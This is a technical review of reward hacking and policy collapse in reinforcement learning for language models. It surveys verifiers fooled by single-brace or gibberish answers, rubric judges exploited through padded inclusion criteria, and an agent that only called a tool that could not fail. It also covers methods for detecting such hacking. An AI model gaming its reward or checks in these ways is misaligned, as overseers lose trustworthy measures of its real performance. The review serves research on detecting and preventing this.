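If a reward model's score is true quality plus an error, as in the analysis by Kwa and colleagues, training reinforces high scores whether they come from quality or error. Suppose that among the responses to a prompt, quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. A response that scores 4 points above the mean has, on average, 2 points of extra quality and 2 points of error. If the standard deviation of quality is only half that of the error, perhaps because the policy has already fixed its obvious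 faults, the same score reflects an average of 0.8 points of extra quality and 3.2 points of error.

In this simple model, quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. In practice, quality can fall if the features that the reward model overrates also make a response worse, as padding does, or if the policy starts to produce text unlike the reward model's training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this *over-optimisation* in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises their finding as showing that optimising against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowers the reward from a "gold" reward model, which stands in for true quality.

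### Maths with only a reward model

Tao and colleagues report a drastic case in which the score of AceMath-7B-RM was the only reward. They trained on four sets of maths problems and tracked accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems.

| Training problems | Mean reward-model score | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath, hard to verify | Below 5 at first, above 30 within 100 steps, above 40 by step 150 | About 0.75 at step 50, below 0.2 at step 100, near 0 at step 150 |
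| OpenMath, mixed | Rises past 35 | About 0.8 at step 100, near 0 at step 150 |
| OpenMath, easy to verify | Rises more slowly | About 0.8 by step 120, then stable |
| DAPO, easy to verify | Rises moderately | Stable at about 0.75 to 0.78 |

A mean score above 30 should have been a warning, because in Tao and colleagues' comparison of checkers, the same reward model gave more than a third of correct answers a score below 7.

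They used no KL penalty for Qwen3-4B-Base and a coefficient of 0.001 for their other model, OctoThinker-8B. The table probably shows Qwen runs, because OctoThinker never scored above 65.2% on MATH500 in the paper's main results. If so, no term in the objective kept the policy close to its starting point.

Tao and colleagues point out that the reward model learned from problems with verifiable answers, so the others are less like its training data. Difficulty may also have contributed. They sorted problems by whether generated solutions passed a rule-based check, so the "hard to verify" set probably includes problems that were too hard to solve. When a policy can't solve a problem, exploiting the reward model may be the easiest way to raise its score. The stable runs might also have failed later, since accuracy on the mixed problems still looked good at step 100.

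It is unclear whether adding a rule-based reward would have prevented the collapse, because the paper's weighted mixtures appear to use only easy-to-verify problems. A moderate weight would probably not have been enough, because the raw learned score has no upper limit. To outweigh a gain of 25 points in that score, the rule would need more than 96% of the weight. Bounding the learned score would fix this, but on hard-to-verify problems the rule also rejects many correct answers. When it rejects every answer in a group, the learned reward alone determines the advantages.

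The collapse is invisible in the paper's main results, where the model trained on hard-to-verify problems with only the reward model scores 79.6% on MATH500. That figure presumably comes from a checkpoint before the collapse. (The paper gives identical scores on all four easy-to-verify tests for the run on mixed problems, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

### A verifier that accepted a single brace

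A policy can also exploit a learned reward that only returns yes or no. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined a rule with a language model to check maths answers. The model judged only the answers that the rule had rejected, so an answer counted as correct if either accepted it. The model was meant to recover correct answers in unusual notation. Rule-based checkers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they missed 14% of correct answers on average.

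Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. With the rule alone, the model's best average accuracy over six benchmarks was 55.1%. Adding an off-the-shelf verifier with 1.5 billion parameters raised this to 58.3%. They then fine-tuned that verifier on about 20,000 examples of correct judgements. On answers the rule had rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

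The more accurate verifier led to a worse training run. After about 450 iterations, the training reward jumped, benchmark accuracy dropped and training eventually collapsed. To find out why, Huang and colleagues generated new answers to 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade them. The training reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades at the point where the reward jumped. It stayed close to them in the runs that used the off-the-shelf verifier or the rule alone.

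The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish. In one example, the correct answer was 0.3, and the verifier interpreted the policy's answer as a set containing 0.3 and marked it as equivalent.

The accuracy test missed this weakness because it used answers from genuine attempts at the problems, and such attempts rarely produce a brace as the answer. Huang and colleagues therefore built 13 kinds of fake answer and measured how often each verifier accepted them. Fine-tuning raised the acceptance rate for empty symbols from 23.6% to 29.5%, and for phrases asserting that the answer is correct from 21.7% to 35.0%. But it lowered the rate for gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, even though gibberish was one of the two exploits the policy used against the fine-tuned verifier.

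The off-the-shelf verifier thus had similar weaknesses, but the policy did not exploit them in the reported run. Whether a policy finds a trick may depend partly on chance, since training can reinforce only what the policy has sampled. Verifiers that gave a verdict without written reasoning were much harder to fool, with acceptance rates of about 1% or less on the six kinds of fake answer reported in detail.

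Although this setup did not use a weighted sum, it shows that a reliable rule can be of little help if it cannot overrule the learned reward. The rule almost never accepted a wrong answer, but every answer it rejected went to the verifier, which alone determined the reward for those answers.

### A better judge with an incomplete checklist

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a judge that misapplies its criteria and criteria that leave something out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that a judge model marked as met.

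For each subject, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judges' verdicts but was not used in training.

At checkpoints 25 iterations apart, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel models rejected. The table also shows the change in overall quality, on a seven-point scale, when models compared the trained and starting policies' responses without seeing the rubric.

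| Measure | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | Rises from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rises from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, medical | −2.26 | −0.95 |
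| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

An exploitation rate can rise even if the policy exploits nothing new, because as real improvement slows, the policy newly meets fewer criteria and the judge's random errors make up a larger share of the new credits. But other evidence also points to hacking. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with that judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316 and was still improving at the last checkpoint.

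The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it covered a related topic instead of the specific point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions.

A stronger judge therefore helped a lot, but it couldn't fix the rubric's flaws. The panel compared the starting model with the medical model trained under the stronger judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it. The trained model's responses scored higher on completeness (+1.07 on the seven-point scale) but lower on conciseness (−2.91), relevance (−1.10) and factual correctness (−0.85).

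The weights inside the rubrics may explain the reward hacking. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% went to criteria that check that claims are true or that something is absent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

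Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they trained only once per configuration. Training with different weights on the two kinds of criteria would test their explanation directly. The rising HealthBench score is consistent with their explanation, because about three quarters of that benchmark's weight also goes to presence criteria, so even an independent benchmark can have the same omissions as the reward.

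### When the check takes over

A rule-based reward has the same weakness. When Yoon and colleagues trained only on programmatic checks, answer quality fell.

In theory, this fall is surprising, because the ideal policy under a weak KL penalty produces the passing responses in the same relative proportions as the reference model does. Suppose 5% of responses are stuffed with keywords and pass 90% of the time, while the rest read naturally and pass 60% of the time. Stuffed responses then make up 7.3% of the responses that pass. A policy that learned exactly which responses pass would write hardly any worse than before.

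But it may be easier for the network to change its style than to learn which natural responses will pass. If style is all it can change, writing only stuffed responses raises the pass rate from 61.5% to 90%. A learned reward can prevent this if it has enough weight. Stuffed responses average 0.3 more passes than natural ones, so with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, natural responses have to score at least 2.7 points higher on the learned reward to offset the difference. With equal weights, 0.3 points would be enough.

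In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on creative-writing prompts, once with only a writing reward and once with only a constraint reward, as baselines for a method that mixes the two. The writing reward came from a reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons. The constraint reward was pass/fail, and a response passed only if a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged that it met every constraint. The constraint reward's output therefore resembles a rule's, but the language model can misjudge a response.

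| Training | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing reward only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Constraint reward only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |

WritingBench and WriteEval measure writing quality, with Claude models as judges. WriteEval reports the share of responses that beat a reference answer, which human experts chose from the outputs of six strong models. ComplexBench tests combinations of constraints, and IFEval tests constraints that a program can check.

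The preprint gives the WritingBench score for the writing reward as 6.35 in its text and 7.05 in its table. Liao and colleagues give 7.05 in both places in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, so that is probably the correct figure. With a score of 7.05, the gain in writing quality is 0.91 points instead of 0.21.

Training on either reward alone improved the quality it measured and damaged the other. In one example from the preprint, a doctor asks for a reply to a patient's thank-you letter and specifies the reply's first sentence. The model trained only on the writing reward produced a warm, professional letter but left out that sentence.

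Liao and colleagues call this run classic reward hacking and conclude that the model exploited the reward model instead of improving its writing. As evidence they cite its high writing reward, its falling IFEval score and the growth of its responses to more than 1,400 tokens on average. But their table shows better writing on both quality benchmarks. Unless the Claude judges also overrate length, the model learned to write better but neglected constraints that its reward didn't measure.

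The constraint run may involve more hacking than the paper suggests. Its score rose by 9 points on ComplexBench, which grades each response using a series of questions, much as the training check does. Its IFEval score fell by 0.6 points, or about three prompts. The policy may have learned to satisfy a checklist without getting better at following constraints in general. IFEval's constraints are also simpler, so the policy may have had less to learn there.

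### Does group normalisation protect against a bad reward model?

*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO can work well with an imperfect reward model as long as the model ranks responses correctly. Normalisation removes the scale of the scores and any error that all the responses in a group share.

When advantages are normalized within a group of responses, adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by a positive factor doesn't change the advantages. But a correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct advantages. If four responses have true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the third gets an advantage of +0.45. If a reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 100, the ranking is unchanged, but the third response gets −0.55, almost as low as the worst response's −0.60. When the learned scores are added to a rule-based reward, even the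 ranking of the totals can be wrong, because it depends on the scale of the learned scores.

Li and colleagues tested their approach on three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A small reward model scored responses to adversarial prompts from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and they trained the policy on the unweighted average of these four scores without a KL penalty. All four scores rose for all three models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 0.655 to 0.756. The same reward model supplied the training reward, so the scores would also have risen if the policy had been exploiting the reward model.

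A small human evaluation is better evidence. Three annotators compared responses to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model in 72% of cases and the original in 10%. So the training did improve the model, but one would also expect improvement early in a run that later goes wrong. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, HealthBench scores rose for 200 steps even with the weaker judge. The bounded scores in Li and colleagues' experiment may also have helped.

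The collapses in the maths experiments occurred with GRPO's normalisation in place. They are compatible with the claim only if the rankings had stopped being correct, which is almost certainly what happened. Even in an easy-to-verify run, AceMath-7B-RM sometimes scored a failing response above a passing one. Ranking accuracy also changes as training changes the responses, so a test before training can't establish that the rankings will stay correct. Li and colleagues concede that a policy could exploit systematic errors and that larger models might find loopholes that smaller ones miss.

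Normalisation can even make matters worse, because it magnifies the reward model's errors in groups of about equally good responses.

### How to detect hacking

The total reward is a poor guide to whether a model is reward hacking, because hacking raises it. Suppose the rule has weight 0.9 and the learned reward 0.1. If the pass rate falls from 80% to 50% while the mean learned score rises from 2 to 6, the total rises from 0.92 to 1.05. Plotting the two rewards separately shows that one is falling as the other rises. A rule can help detect hacking even with a weight of zero. In the maths runs trained only on a reward model, checking answers on MATH500 revealed the collapse.

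Separate reward curves don't reveal hacking when the policy exploits one reward without lowering the other. Detecting it then takes an evaluator from outside the training loop, such as the GPT-4o check that Huang and colleagues ran at each checkpoint. Similarly, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same responses every 20 steps, using prompts unlike the training data. A widening gap between their scores is a sign of hacking, as is a growing share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. Hacking can still go undetected if both judges make the same mistake.

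Running several frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses and compute each response's average log-probability per token with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big]$$

The gap, $\Delta$, is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, $\Delta$ and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, and their correlation was between 0.91 and 0.97. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it gave no signal to stop earlier.

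However, this signal misses any problem that the rubric omits. Under the stronger judge, $\Delta$ kept improving to the end of training. The panel revealed a problem only when it judged without the rubric and preferred the starting model's responses.

Researchers also need a way to test the detectors, because nobody knows exactly when hacking begins in an ordinary run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) builds known biases into a judge, so that researchers can see when the policy starts to exploit them. The paper uses this set-up to explore whether an AI agent can tell from training logs alone when hacking began.

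## When does the policy collapse, and is the weighting to blame?

Reward hacking can end with a model that responds the same way to every prompt. Papers call this collapse, but some use the word for a fall in entropy and others for a sudden loss of accuracy. Each can happen without the other two, so a reward weight may cause one but not another.

### Falling entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. At each point in a response, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The entropy of that choice is

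$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\, \log \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far. Four tokens with probabilities of 25% each give an entropy of $\log 4$, or 1.39. If one token has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

Training logs usually show entropy averaged over tokens, but papers compute this average differently. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages within each response first, so every response counts equally. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) pools the tokens of all responses before averaging, so long responses count for more. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* defines entropy over whole responses, which equals the expected sum of the token entropies.

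This makes low token entropy easy to misread. In *ReCo* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model ended GRPO training with an entropy of 0.0409 per token. Over 1,000 tokens that is about 41 nats, the same as an even choice among more than $10^{17}$ responses, though many of these would differ only in wording. With the paper's own method, which is meant to keep GRPO from concentrating probability, entropy ended four times as high, at 0.1636. The two runs had KL values on a similar scale, so distance from the reference model did not distinguish them.

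High entropy isn't always a good sign either. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that entropy can rise because the policy spreads its probability among invalid outputs.

### One template for every prompt

A policy can also keep its entropy and stop responding to the prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this *template collapse*. They split the variety of a model's reasoning $Z$ across prompts $X$ into two parts:

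$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety of reasoning within one prompt, which ordinary entropy measures. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, is how much one can learn about the prompt from the reasoning. Suppose there are four equally common prompts, and the model picks evenly among the same four stock texts for all of them. The entropy within a prompt is 1.39 nats and the mutual information is 0. If each prompt instead has its own four texts, the entropy stays at 1.39 nats but the mutual information rises to 1.39.

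Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information by computing how probable each piece of reasoning is under every prompt in the batch. One simple measure is how often the reasoning is most probable under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, a fully collapsed policy would score about 1.6%, which is chance.

In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The prompts were ranked by how much the rewards varied within each group, and training was run four times, each time on a different quarter of the prompts.

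| Prompts used in training | Success rate | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The run on the lowest-variance prompts had the second-highest entropy but only about half the success rate of the best run. Across runs with various training settings, success had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the best mutual-information measure and between −0.11 and −0.14 with entropy.

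A correlation of 0.39 is only moderate, and Wang and colleagues report one exception. When they kept only the best and worst responses to each prompt, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

For tasks with few possible actions, counting actions is enough to detect collapse. For example, the share of turns on which an agent uses its most common tool shows whether it has converged on one action.

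### Losing accuracy

A loss of accuracy shows up only in a test independent of the training reward. *What Broke & Why* mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Accuracy also fell in Tao and colleagues' maths run on hard-to-verify problems.

Entropy is a poor substitute for such a test. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on maths problems and compared entropy with benchmark scores during training. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the rank correlation was −0.89, so scores tended to be higher when entropy was lower. The correlation was +0.63 for instruction following, +0.42 for the 2024 AIME maths competition, and between −0.15 and +0.09 for the other four maths tests. Entropy and skill both change during training, so even the strong correlations don't show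 that one causes the other.

A model can also converge on a template and still do well on some measures of success. In the process-diagram study, the Qwen model that settled on one template still produced valid diagrams almost every time.

### The slide generator that only reviewed its work

Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, describe a run that lost both its variety of actions and its ability to do the task. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to make business presentations by calling 14 tools, for tasks such as searching the web, writing an outline and generating a slide. Six scores from 0 to 1 measured the quality of a deck:

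| Component | Weight | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Titles, sections and word counts | 1.0 | Rules |
| Number of slides and successful rendering | 2.0 | Rules |
| Relevance, grounding, uniqueness and flow | 2.0 | Mostly word overlap and counts |
| Design of the slide's code | 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
| Appearance of the rendered slide | 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
| Recovery of the original brief from the slides | 2.0 | A language model's guess, compared with the brief |

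Deck quality was the weighted average, with half the nominal weight on rules and half on scores that depended on a language model. The reward for each action was the change in deck quality plus a small adjustment of +0.01 for a successful action, +0.1 for successfully finishing the deck, or −0.02 for a failed action. The GRPO reward function also gave −1 for a failed call and −2 for output that the program could not read as a call.

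One tool, `review_deck`, returned information about the deck without changing it. It always reported success, even when there were no slides.

The table shows the average training reward, with the quality of the decks that saved versions of the model produced on 48 test briefs.

| Training steps | Average training reward | Deck quality at a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | 0.544 (untrained model) |
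| 50–99 | −0.953 | |
| 100–149 | −0.933 | |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | |
| 200–249 | −0.593 | 0.724 (step 200) |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | 0 (step 300) |
| 350–399 | −0.125 | |
| 400–449 | −0.105 | |
| 500 onwards | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0 (step 1,000) |

At step 200, the model finished 46 of the 48 presentations. At step 300, it took two useful actions and then called `review_deck` for the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000, it called `review_deck` on all 35 turns and made no slides, and it received a bonus of 0.01 for each call, or 0.35 in total. The training reward kept improving while the model stopped doing the task. Kumar and Arunachalam at first took the wide spread of rewards around step 300 as a sign of healthy variety.

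The paper attributes the collapse to the lack of a KL penalty, the 0.01 bonus, and the use of only two responses per group, but it does not test any of these separately. Its other run also had no KL penalty and did not collapse, but that run used 3 example presentations instead of 48 and ended at step 200, before the larger run collapsed.

The bonus probably didn't cause the collapse. Every successful action earned it, including making a slide, so it favoured `review_deck` only over actions that failed. Over a whole episode, a typical deck from the step-200 model would have earned about 1.0, nearly three times as much as 35 reviews.

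Judging by the training log, the penalties seem to be the cause instead. Kumar and Arunachalam also list the lowest and highest average reward in each stretch of steps, and all of these figures are multiples of 1/16, as they would be if each were an average of 16 whole-number rewards. Bonuses of 0.01 or gains in deck quality would break this pattern. No average rose above zero. The training reward therefore seems to have consisted almost entirely of the penalties of −1 and −2, and a policy can best avoid those by calling the tool that cannot fail.

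The penalties would have dominated even if quality had counted. The step-200 model's decks gained about 0.03 in quality per turn. With a penalty of 1 for each failure, a useful action earns more than a review on average only if it fails less than about 3% of the time. Removing the bonus would hardly change that figure.

In a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards tie, so a gain of 0.03 counts as much as avoiding a penalty of 1. That should have helped the useful tools, as long as they usually succeeded and the reward reflected the gain. If the reward contained only penalties, `review_deck` would never receive a lower reward than the other samples in its group, whatever the group's size.

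A KL penalty might have prevented the collapse, but only a strong one. Suppose a useful call fails 5% of the time and so costs 0.05 on average. In the ideal policy, this multiplies the odds in favour of a review by 1.6 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by $e^{50}$ at $\beta = 0.001$. (GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes these values in practice.)

The six quality weights are therefore unlikely to be the cause of the collapse. A more plausible cause is that the failure penalties are too large relative to the whole quality score, which a run with smaller penalties would test.

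### Entropy falls with a single reward

Poor weighting between rewards cannot be the only cause of collapse. Jin and colleagues used only a rule-based reward, so there was nothing to weight it against, and entropy still fell rapidly under ordinary GRPO. They trace the fall mainly to tokens with positive advantages. The policy mostly samples tokens it already favours, and reinforcing them concentrates its probability further.

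Clipping affects whether entropy collapses. With the usual limit of 0.2, clipping stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. That cap is 1.2% for a token at 1% but an unreachable 108% for a token at 90%, so the upper limit restrains only less likely tokens. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28, entropy rose instead of collapsing. Loosening the lower limit by the same amount let unlikely tokens with negative advantages fall further, which produced the worst collapse of the settings they tried. Removing clipping gave higher entropy than any setting except the raised upper limit.

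Stale samples also affect entropy. GRPO implementations often generate one batch of responses and then update the model several times, so the later updates use responses from an outdated policy. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch. More updates made entropy fall faster under the default clipping and rise faster under the raised upper limit. They also increased the training reward, but average accuracy on the maths tests improved by less than one percentage point, and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell.

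Less varied training data also led to lower entropy in most comparisons. An adaptive bonus, which rewarded entropy only when it fell below its starting level, kept entropy near that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose and ended higher than with ordinary GRPO, so the improvement did not require a loss of entropy.

The learning rate may also have contributed to the collapse. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained more steadily at a rate of $10^{-6}$, while a higher rate produced larger fluctuations but better accuracy. Kumar and Arunachalam used $5 \times 10^{-5}$. They were training a small set of added parameters, for which high rates are common, but they did not try a lower rate.

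### Does group size matter?

Small groups lose some of the learning signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, with a pass/fail reward, groups of eight retain 93% of a very large group's expected update for prompts that the model solves half the time and 54% for prompts that it solves 5% of the time. Groups of two retain 50% and 22%.

A weaker signal can hurt training without collapsing the policy, and results differ on how much it hurts. In *Search-E1* (2026), cutting groups from five responses to three lowered the score by 0.9 points. In *Comparative Analysis*, the training objective fluctuated less with groups of four or eight than with groups of two. By contrast, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a paper in which groups of two matched or beat groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks.

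Wang and colleagues kept the total at 128 responses per step and varied the number of responses per prompt. Success on Sokoban was 23.6% with one response per prompt, 18.8% with two, 24.2% with four and 15.6% with 16. Larger groups meant fewer prompts per step, which could also explain the differences. GRPO gets no signal from a single response per prompt, so these runs presumably used PPO, which doesn't depend on groups for its baseline.

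### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows how a KL penalty relates to entropy:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_a \pi(a)\, \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$$

The penalty favours policies that have high entropy and choose actions that are likely under the reference model. The paper concludes that a policy with this penalty cannot collapse, because the ideal policy gives every action a probability above zero. That is true but offers little protection, because when $\beta$ is small, even a slight difference in reward between two responses makes the worse one's probability negligible.

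*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* tests how $\beta$ affects diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded either answer with 1. They trained with several values of $\beta$, including 0.001 and 0.03, and several random seeds. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. Most of the runs still earned a reward close to 1, so measuring correctness alone would not have revealed the collapse.

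The ideal policy doesn't fully explain this result. When rewards are equal, it keeps the reference model's proportions, so it can't produce only 2 if the reference model gives 1 a higher probability. The training process must have caused some runs to settle on 2.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reproduces such a process in a toy problem with three correct outputs. The output that starts out most likely gets sampled most, so it gets reinforced most and eventually takes nearly all the probability. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per output, the expected update to the score of a correct output $y$ is proportional to $\pi(y)(1-J)$, where $J$ is the pass rate. Suppose two correct outputs have probabilities of 40% and 10%, and the rest is on wrong answers. A step of size 1 then raises their scores by 0.20 and 0.05, and the ratio between their probabilities grows from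 4 to about 4.6. Once every response passes, the reward-driven updates stop, and only the KL penalty can restore the balance.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. To remedy collapse, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. Among responses above a quality threshold, they give higher rewards to those that are less likely under the reference model, by exactly the amount that makes all responses above the threshold equally probable in the ideal policy. With this change, many of the runs gave both integers about equally often.

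A KL penalty may also fail to keep a policy responsive to its prompts. Wang and colleagues list it among the causes of template collapse, because it acts with the same strength even when all responses to a prompt earn similar rewards and the reward signal is weak. This is hard to accept, because the penalty pulls the policy towards a reference model whose reasoning does depend on the prompt. The explanation is more plausible for an entropy bonus. In their sweep, changing either coefficient mostly changed entropy and had little effect on mutual information.

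### How a weight could contribute

In theory, the weight on a learned reward and $\beta$ jointly affect entropy. Suppose four responses pass the rule, are equally likely under the reference model, and have learned scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table gives the entropy of the ideal policy over these four responses.

| Weight on the rule | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
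| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 1.36 | 1.29 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

With a strong KL penalty, entropy falls gradually as the learned reward gains weight. With a weak penalty, a weight of just 0.1 on the learned reward is enough to put almost all the probability on a single response. Real training runs stop long before they reach this ideal policy. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model with GRPO on a reward model alone, its average number of distinct answers barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, though the answers became more similar in meaning.

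With GRPO, even an accurate learned reward could also make the policy lose entropy faster. The learned reward still drives updates in saturated groups, where every response gets the same rule-based reward, so a run with mixed rewards learns from more groups per step than a run with the rule alone.

### The comparison that would settle it

To isolate the effect of the weighting, researchers would have to start every run from the same model and keep the data, learning rate, clipping, updates per batch, group size and $\beta$ fixed. They would train with several weights, using the same set of random seeds for each, and record entropy, mutual information and each reward separately throughout. They would measure quality with an evaluator not used in training. A run with random scores in place of the learned ones would show how much of any effect comes just from having more updates.

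Determining whether the weighting is to blame would take many runs, because a run usually collapses completely or not at all. Suppose three of five runs collapse with one weighting and none of five with another. If the weighting made no difference, all three collapses would fall in the first set by chance one time in 12.

Each of the experiments described so far covers part of this design. Jin and colleagues varied one training setting at a time and tracked entropy throughout, while GX-Chen and colleagues varied $\beta$ over several seeds and measured diversity alongside reward, but both used a single reward. The sweeps on maths and process diagrams varied the weights but compared the finished models' test scores, mostly from one run per setting. Only the diagram study links a particular weighting to a collapse, but one of its runs with equal weights ended in almost the same state.

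## What does rewarding consistent reasoning cost in correctness and quality?

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before their final answer. In template collapse, this reasoning stops depending on the prompt. The reasoning can also fail to support the answer that follows it. A rule that checks only the answer gives a correct answer full marks even if the reasoning points to a different one. Some developers therefore add a reward for consistent reasoning, but the more weight it gets, the less the correctness reward influences the update.

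### Three meanings of consistency

"Consistency" can mean that the written steps support the final answer. A rule can test this crudely by comparing the last number in the reasoning with the answer. Researchers mostly use a trained model to check reasoning written in ordinary prose.

Consistency can also mean that the steps don't contradict one another. Checking this generally requires a learned judge, because two sentences can conflict without sharing a word. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a video model whose later steps could conflict with earlier ones, but the paper's reward scores only how well the reasoning supports the answer.

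Other researchers call reasoning consistent when it stays in one language, usually the prompt's. A rule-based reward is enough for this, since a program can count words or run a language detector.

Suppose pens come in packs of three for €2, and a question asks what 12 pens cost. A model calculates that 12 pens make 3 packs, costing €6, but then answers €8, which is correct because 12 pens make 4 packs. The response scores 1 on an answer check, 0 on a reward for reasoning that supports the answer, and 1 on a language check.

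The model could gain the missing point by correcting the number of packs. It could also change its answer to €6, which would gain the point for support but lose the one for correctness, leaving an equally weighted sum unchanged. Or it could keep the first mistake and add a second by writing that 3 packs cost €8. That response would probably earn all three points despite both errors.

### Hard, continuous and hybrid rewards

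The workshop paper *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) compared a plain answer check with a graded reward that included reasoning quality and consistency. The answer check, called the "hard" reward, gives 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, plus a small bonus (0.2, for example) for putting the reasoning and answer in the required tags. The total is capped at 1, so the bonus matters only when the answer is wrong.

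The "continuous" reward is a weighted sum of four components:

$$R_{\text{cont}} = \omega_C R_{\text{correct}} + \omega_P R_{\text{perp}} + \omega_R R_{\text{reason}} + \omega_I R_{\text{consist}}$$

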